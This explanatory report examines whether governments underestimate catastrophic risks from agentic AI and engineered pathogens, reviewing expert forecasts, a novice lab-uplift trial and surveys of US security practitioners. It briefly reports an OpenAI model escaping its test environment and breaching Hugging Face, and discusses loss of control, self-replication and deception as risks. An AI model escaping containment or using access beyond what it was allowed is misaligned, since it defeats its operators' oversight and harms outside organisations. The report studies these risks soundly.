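# Do Policymakers Underestimate Catastrophic Risks from Agentic AI and Biotechnology? The Evidence on How Governments and Elites See Them

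## What it would mean for policymakers to underestimate a catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes death or damage on a worldwide scale. The older examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Newer ones come from artificial intelligence that acts with little human direction and from pathogens engineered in laboratories. Many researchers and campaigners argue that the governments of developed countries take these newer dangers too lightly. Others say that officials judge them about right, or that the warnings are exaggerated.

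The claim that policymakers underestimate catastrophic risks is hard to test. "Underestimate" might refer to what officials believe or to what they do, which can differ. It also implies a correct estimate of the risk, which nobody has.

### Where the threshold lies

Researchers disagree widely about how many deaths make a catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, traces the most common threshold to Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who set it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. Later authors raised it to a tenth of the world's population, and one group to a quarter. A quarter is now about two billion people, or about 200 times the 10 million threshold.

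Whether Covid-19 counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, Covid-19 meets it on the highest estimates (around 20 million) but not on the usual count of 7 million. Both figures are far below a tenth of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million dead, killed only 5.4% of the people then living.

Existential risk, at the extreme end of the same scale, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Congress wrote both terms into American law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits existential risk to extinction and defines global catastrophic risk as anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, without specifying a number of deaths.

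Surveys also define catastrophe differently. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American security practitioners about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in rounds, where experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own), set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, so an event that kills nobody can qualify. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of the world's population. Someone who answers 10% to one of these questions and 1% to another may therefore be consistent.

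### Agents and pathogens

Agentic AI means systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software, with little human direction. A chatbot can suggest an itinerary for a trip, while the agentic system described in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other plans. Agentic systems are more dangerous because they can change other systems. According to *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), errors then spread into records and later decisions. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which rises with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the surroundings, and the system's adaptability and autonomy.

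The worst outcome people fear from such systems is loss of control, in which AI acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. In July 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026). That was far from a catastrophe, but people worry about this sort of behaviour in more capable systems.

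Sundaram and Mani quote a widely accepted definition of catastrophic biological risk. It covers natural outbreaks, pathogens that someone deliberately makes and releases, and engineered pathogens that escape from a laboratory, where the resulting disaster exceeds what governments and companies can together control. Natural outbreaks matter here mainly as precedents. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies to deliberate misuse. Biosecurity is the general name for measures against deliberate and accidental release.

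AI could add to this risk through "uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without the AI system. A model that only repeats what any textbook contains therefore gives very little uplift. In 2025 major developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI. This is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models do give such help. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* notes from the same review that practical barriers to making such weapons leave the real-world effect quite uncertain.

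### Whose judgement counts

In this report, policymakers are elected politicians, their staff, and civil, military and intelligence officials. Policy elites also include the advisers, analysts and advocates who influence policymakers. Published studies mix the two groups. *THE TIPPING POINT IS HERE* (2026), by the survey firm Povaddo, reports the views of 301 American and European "public policy experts", including lawmakers and staffers but also advocates and analysts. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) count civil society groups and private companies among their "global policymakers", arguing that much governing happens outside government.

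Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closer to surveying the narrow group. Of their 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, though the sample also includes academics and technologists. The distinction matters because an advocate's complaint that governments fall short, even if fair, is not evidence of what policymakers themselves believe.

### Belief, attention and response

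A government can underweight a risk in belief, attention or response. Belief is the probability and harm that policymakers assign to the risk, attention is the time and words they give it, and response is the money and rules they devote to it.

A health official might believe there is a one-in-ten chance that an engineered pathogen will kill ten million people during her career, and ask the treasury for money to prepare. A United Nations health-security specialist told Nathan and Hyams that the finance ministry then tends to ask what "preparedness" means and what return the investment will bring, and budget officers have no standard definition to work from. If the official gets nothing, her government's response may be inadequate, but she has not underestimated the risk. Nathan and Hyams see a parallel in climate policy, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science but do not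 act on it decisively. Lack of time may partly explain this; one of their interviewees compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

Governments can also respond to a risk without the elected politician involved believing in it. Another interviewee helped a congressional staffer change some minor wording in a directive, and the change steered a significant sum towards ethics research on one kind of catastrophic risk. The member of Congress the staffer worked for did not really care about the issue or understand it.

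Attention is the easiest of these to observe and to read too much into. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic now pay more attention to loss of control. But a minister who mentions it in a speech might put the chance at 1% or at 30%, or might never have thought of a number.

It is just as risky to infer belief from response. In their survey report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its operators intend.) An official could agree with that sentence and still think an AI disaster quite likely, if falling behind a rival seemed more dangerous. To show that the official was wrong, a critic would have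 to examine both risks. In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, argue that security practitioners have largely reached the right verdict about AI but their institutions have not acted on it. Yet in their written answers, the respondents almost unanimously criticized their community's beliefs, saying that it underestimates the pace of AI progress.

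### Too low compared with what?

If an official thinks that one house in a million catches fire each year, fire statistics can prove her wrong. No such record exists for runaway AI or an engineered pandemic, so the benchmark for an official's estimate of those risks has to come from somebody's judgement, and people's judgements differ.

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. His estimate was about one in ten for AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Ord warned of significant uncertainty, and Sundaram and Mani report that critics object that the figures are subjective and take too little account of the evidence.

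Estimates differ widely even for volcanic eruptions, which should be easier to assess because past ones left traces in rock and ice. Ord put the risk at one in 10,000 for this century, while Mani, in an earlier paper with Michael Cassidy, argued that the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption might be as high as one in six. An official who believed the risk was one in a hundred would be a hundred times too high by Ord's estimate and about seventeen times too low by the other. Much of the gap probably exists because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord's is for an eruption that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is far more extreme than a threat to civilisation. Officials and experts can likewise disagree about AI risk because they have different outcomes in mind.

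Policymakers can do without an agreed probability, or at least find a better basis for debating it. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would give officials a cost to compare with their budgets, though someone would still have to judge how often such a disaster would occur.

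Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead asked respondents to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2050 and to give the highest risk that society should accept in return for leadership in AI. Among the 56 who gave concrete answers to both, 45% put the risk in a higher band than their own limit and another 16% put it in the same band. Because the limit comes from the respondents themselves, the comparison shows whether they find the risk tolerable, but not whether their estimates are accurate.

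Another option is to agree on triggers beforehand. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes "if-then" commitments, under which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and must adopt set precautions once a model reaches it. They are meant to address the "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of making policy while AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence about them. One could hold a government to such a trigger without settling the odds of disaster, if everyone had first agreed where to set it.

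### A worked example

Suppose that in 2026 an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 5%. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that 40% of its survey respondents gave at least that figure. If the right figure is 12%, the official underestimates the risk by more than half, but if it is 2%, the official overestimates the risk by a factor of 2.5.

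Waiting until 2050 would hardly settle the matter. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who put the risk at 2% will have given that outcome a 98% chance, and one who put it at 12% will have given it 88%. The ratio is about 1.1, which is a very weak reason to prefer the first forecaster.

The time horizon adds a separate difficulty. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the chance of getting through 24 years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting that equal to 0.95 gives *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/24), or about 0.2% a year. Over two years it comes to about 0.4%. The same conversion for both benchmarks, extended to a century, gives these figures:

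| Chance by 2050 | Per year | Over two years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 12% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 41% |

The figures in each row all express a single belief. To a member of the US House of Representatives, who faces voters every two years, a 0.4% risk over that period may seem negligible. The same risk comes to 19% over a century, which looks like an emergency. It also looks different when multiplied by the harm, since a 0.2% annual chance of at least 10 million deaths means an expected toll of more than 20,000 deaths a year.

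Assuming constant risk is convenient but probably wrong for AI. An official who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in the 2030s would put most of the 5% after their arrival, and less than 0.4% in the next two years. Still, comparing a five-year estimate with one for 2050 requires some conversion of this kind. A 10% risk over five years, if it held steady, would become roughly 40% over 24 years.

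### Who claims neglect, and what could settle it

In September 2026, Sanger and Volz reported both warnings of civilisation's end and what they called government paralysis in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. More than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. In the Povaddo survey, 61% said that governments around the world were falling short on the harms of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the same complaint about pandemics and climate change before the present alarm about AI, in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, when it backed the bill that became the 2022 law.

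President Trump, the most prominent person on the other side, told a reporter that he was not concerned that AI might lead to human extinction, and that he worried about failing to win the AI race. Sanger and Volz add that many computer scientists also think the warnings are overblown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed security practitioners, who disagreed about whether their own community is too fearful or not fearful enough. A few thought it made both mistakes, overrating what AI can do today and underrating how hard it is to build into military equipment.

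Expert forecasts and tests of AI systems provide evidence about the benchmark. Surveys are the most direct evidence of belief, but their results depend heavily on who answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a convenience sample recruited through professional networks and referrals. They received 111 responses to 350 invitations, all from people based in the United States, and people who already thought AI was important may have been more likely to reply. Survey results are also sometimes misreported. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the Institute for Security and Technology's own announcement said that 33% of respondents expected it.

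Interviews can bring out reasons that a questionnaire misses, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people and claim only to show the range of attitudes. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to the language they already use. Searching speeches for "global catastrophic risk" would miss officials who work on the problem but use the milder term. Official risk assessments have a different weakness, because a rating negotiated by many departments may not match what any one minister thinks.

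Budgets and laws are the strongest evidence of how governments respond to a risk, but their timing can be interpreted in more than one way. TechTarget reports in *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* that the Trump administration issued its order on early government access to new AI models only after a cybersecurity scare. Officials who ignore a danger until it causes trouble would act this way, but so would officials who waited for evidence and acted when some arrived. Experiments can help separate these explanations by testing how officials revise their estimates when they receive new information, although an invented scenario has none of the consequences of a real decision. The record of past warnings bears on how far officials should trust the people who raise the alarm, but a warning that prompted effective precautions can look, years later, just like a false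 one.

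## What experts, forecasters and tests say about the size of the risks

Published estimates of the chance of an AI or biological catastrophe range from well below 1% to more than 20%. Some come from specialists and others from superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Experiments and real incidents can also inform the estimates, but none directly measures the chance of a catastrophe.

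### AI catastrophe by 2030

The highest estimates are in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 types of risk, from toxic content to weapons, and each expert rated only the types they knew about. For each type, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to September 2030.

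The average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which include deception, weapons design and an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself. It was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Engineered pathogens have no separate figure because they fall in the weapons category, which also covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear weapons.

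All of these figures assume business as usual, in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. The experts also rated a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons both fell to 12%, and the risk from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. Officials' estimates are comparable with the panel's only if both assume the same scenario. An official who puts a risk at 12% because she expects her government to act does not disagree with an expert who puts it at 21.5% if nobody acts.

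The study also defines catastrophe very broadly, to include a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or a power failure across several countries. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who expects AI to make cybercrime far more expensive could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI agents will kill millions.

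The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions. That seems high for toxic content and the devaluation of human creativity. For toxic content, they may have been thinking of the civil wars that the study's scale lists as an extreme result. The format may also have inflated the numbers, since people dividing 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave the last one empty.

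The researchers warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. They didn't ask about the combined risk, and the 18 categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a weapons risk and as a dangerous capability. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. With overlapping risks, the combined chance must still be at least the 21.5% for the most likely single risk, but it could be only slightly higher.

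The researchers argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite two from American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can check their estimates against a long record of dam failures, but the Delphi figures only summarize what the experts believe.

### AI and engineered pathogens by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts, discussed most of them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

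The table shows each group's median forecast for the period up to 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, those for AI from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
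|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

On AI, the two groups disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, and less about whether it would end in extinction. The experts thought a catastrophe about six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe implies that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction 25% of the time for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

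Experts and superforecasters differ by less than a factor of four on the chance that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity. Their largest disagreement about engineered pathogens is over how much worse such a catastrophe could get. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe implies that one catastrophe in three would end in extinction according to the experts, and one in 80 according to the superforecasters. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people. A health ministry probably cares more about the smaller disagreement, since it would want to prevent 800 million deaths whether or not the same pathogen could kill everybody.

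The biology figures come from very few people. The institute classed 14 participants as experts in biological risk, many of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no attacks with biological weapons to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, fewer than the superforecasters expected, but gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could start. They might also have been thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself. Or they may have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

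Most teams in the tournament thought that better technology would allow more people to make dangerous pathogens. The forecasters who gave low estimates often doubted that anyone would want to use them, because a disease is harder to direct at an enemy than bullets, poisons or nuclear weapons. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent, and that a few people might want to kill indiscriminately.

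### How accurate the forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change and to assume that current trends will continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

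Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. The forecasts are also old, since participants last revised them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

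These results are some evidence for the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, because more capable AI could do more damage. But the questions were about what AI can do, not how dangerous it is, and the four results count for less than four separate ones would because they all depend on the same technology. Across all the scored questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-run risk.

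### How much AI adds to biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert in the resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put the chance at 0.3% a year, or about 7% over 24 years if the risk held steady. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would fall far short of a global catastrophe on the usual definitions, and Covid-19 killed at least 70 times that number.

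The experts then revised their estimates for scenarios in which large language models (the technology behind chatbots) reached certain levels of skill. The median estimate rose to 1.5% a year if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

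Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% a year, or about 30% over 24 years. But after o3 had passed the test, the institute asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before it considered any advance in AI. The two panels had different mixes of people, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. The experts in the first survey may also have overestimated how much such a result would alarm them.

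Safeguards greatly lowered the forecasts. In a scenario where AI allows half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts evidently believed that governments could remove most of the added risk, so an official who plans such a law could reasonably give a much lower estimate than one who doesn't.

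*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures with a model that is based on historical cases and expert estimates and covers only epidemics started by a lone terrorist. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also gave significant results, the yearly risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The author converts this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths in an average epidemic. An official who looked only at the annual probability could easily miss the size of the expected toll.

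### A trial with novices in a laboratory

All of these forecasts depend on how much help AI gives to someone with little training. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, measured this in a randomized trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus.

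Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups were roughly equal in size, and the rates correspond to about four people with AI and five without it.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. But the result rules out the very large effect that many people expected. Before seeing the result, the 77 forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with AI would succeed. The group's four successes would be unlikely if its true success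 rate were above about 13%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that AI might help novices make biological weapons. The trial suggests that the practical barriers to this were still high in mid-2025. It doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has many of the skills the novices lacked. Newer models may also do better than the ones in the trial. The participants received all the materials they needed, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

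The forecasters treated the trial as relevant but limited evidence. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median for that case was 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to only about double the risk. Presumably they thought that a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the barriers to attacks and accidents.

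After seeing the result, the forecasters still expected AI to become more useful. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both groups in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress, so these forecasts could be too low.

### What a real breach adds

Accidents as well as experiments have shown what AI agents can do. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside organization.

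The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. People may still be able to stop a system that breaks its operators' rules, so breaking them does not necessarily mean a loss of control. To kill millions, an agent would also need a way to turn access to computers into mass physical harm, and breaking into a company that hosts AI models does not show that it has one.

How much the breach should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She thinks a breach like this was certain by 2026 if the world is heading for a catastrophe, and 50% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, her estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If she had thought a breach 90% likely even if no catastrophe is coming, it should rise only to about 5.5%. Two officials could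 therefore react quite differently to the same news and both be reasoning correctly.

The Delphi panel finished its last round eight months before the breach, and the 2022 tournament was even earlier. Their estimates were therefore made without knowledge of the breach, although many of the experts may have expected something like it.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares its results with earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figure of 21.5% is at least 60 times as high, but the tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and the Delphi study set it at one million. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked American security practitioners about a different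 threshold, 10 million deaths by 2050, so neither set of estimates can serve directly as a benchmark for the practitioners' answers.

The Delphi figures are means, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. This difference probably matters a good deal here, because the Delphi experts disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

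People's estimates of a risk can depend on the format in which they are asked to give them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, respondents gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds (such as one in 10,000) instead of percentages. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, one of its employees suggested that the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could leave a large error.

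Differences in definitions and formats don't explain all of the disagreement, however. The 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial all answered the same question about an outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Experts' forecasts about their own fields have not been consistently more accurate than those of superforecasters. In several cases where the outcome is now known, specialists expected larger changes than superforecasters did, which proved more accurate for AI benchmarks but less accurate for climate technology. Experts in the 2022 tournament expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was still $7.50. For the laboratory trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of novices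 with AI would succeed, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The groups in that survey were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Still, it looks as though specialists do better when their field moves quickly and worse when practical obstacles hold it back. Either could apply to AI catastrophe, depending on whether one thinks mainly about the speed of software progress or about the obstacles to causing mass death.

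Selection very likely explains some of the disagreement too. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusual even among those who signed up. Of the 826 people the Delphi researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

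Selection explains who took part, but not why they hardly changed their minds after four months of exchanging arguments, with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could check their forecasts for decades. The paper supports this with the finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

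Two other results from the tournament suggest that general temperament influences people's estimates. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, although these subjects have little in common technically. Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk. But predicting others' answers well doesn't make someone right about the risks, and a pessimist could argue that anyone who understands one of these dangers has good reason to take the others seriously.

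Some participants blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. One recalled spending 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments, and by then had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. If these participants are right, the failure to agree is weaker evidence of stubbornness than Karger and colleagues take it to be.

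There is little evidence that people who fear an AI catastrophe expect powerful AI to arrive sooner than others do. In 2022 the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, yet they disagreed more about extinction from AI than about any other long-run question. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen once powerful AI exists. In 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when they expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work), and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked the panel to make many of its forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. This examines the disagreement more directly, because two people who give different answers for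 the same scenario must disagree about something other than how fast AI will improve.

New evidence may reduce disagreement more than argument does. In the second survey about the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk varied much less than before. By then, the respondents had seen both the trial's result and each other's forecasts, so it is unclear how much they converged because of the evidence and how much because they didn't want to stand out.

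## Surveys of officials, legislators and policy professionals

Expert forecasts give a rough idea of the size of the risks, and surveys can show whether officials agree. In 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who work, or used to work, in American national security. They asked for probabilities as well as opinions, so their survey is the most direct evidence on how likely officials think an AI catastrophe is. Other surveys have asked elected politicians and policy professionals in Europe vaguer questions.

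### What American security practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, wrote the questionnaire between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took an estimated 30 to 50 minutes. The think tank offered each of the 111 respondents $150. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

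Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most of the others chose a figure between 1% and 5%. Respondents thought extinction much less likely, and more than half gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing it within the next 50 years.

The practitioners do not seem to take AI lightly, and few dismissed the danger. It is hard to say whether they are more worried than the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose median estimate was a 2.1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The practitioners considered a shorter period but a minimum death toll about one-eightieth as large.

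Respondents gave much higher figures for loss of control. The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents at 15% or below and another quarter at 75% or above.

An official who gives 33% for loss of control and less than 5% for a catastrophe must expect most losses of control to kill fewer than 10 million people, at least before 2050. Several respondents described oversight eroding slowly, as an organization forgets what it has handed over to AI and its staff lose the skills to take the work back. Others may have been thinking of an AI suddenly escaping control. An answer about loss of control is therefore weak evidence of how many deaths someone expects.

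Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. This overstated their confidence, since the median respondent put the chance at 33%.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come first, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. Someone who expects a clear warning can reasonably put off burdensome precautions, so this disagreement could matter as much for policy as the disagreement about probabilities.

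The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The foreword compares this to the physicist Arthur Compton's judgment in 1942 about whether the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was low enough to continue developing the bomb. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher (including 12% at 20% or higher), and 24% were too uncertain to give a limit.

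### How many people each figure represents

The institute calls it striking that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. The foreword nevertheless attributes this view to a majority of respondents. The other 55 people might have answered differently, especially if they avoided concrete answers because they found the numbers meaningless.

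The 34 also include nine people whose estimate fell in the same range as their limit. Someone who put the risk at 1.5% and would tolerate 4% would be one of them, because both figures fall between 1% and 5%. The other 25 clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept.

Some of the survey's other findings come from even fewer people, because the sections on specific weapons and on cybersecurity were optional. The table gives approximate numbers. For the general questions, the percentages cover only people who gave a valid answer, so the true numbers may be somewhat lower.

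| Finding | People who answered | Share | People it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 | Up to 111 | 40% | Up to 44 |
| At least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 | Up to 111 | 26% | Up to 29 |
| At least a 10% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Up to 111 | 87% | Up to 97 |
| Risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit | 56 | 61% | 34 |
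| AI tilts the balance in cyberspace towards attackers | 42 | 57% | 24 |
| AI tilts the balance in biological and chemical weapons towards attackers | 25 | 52% | 13 |

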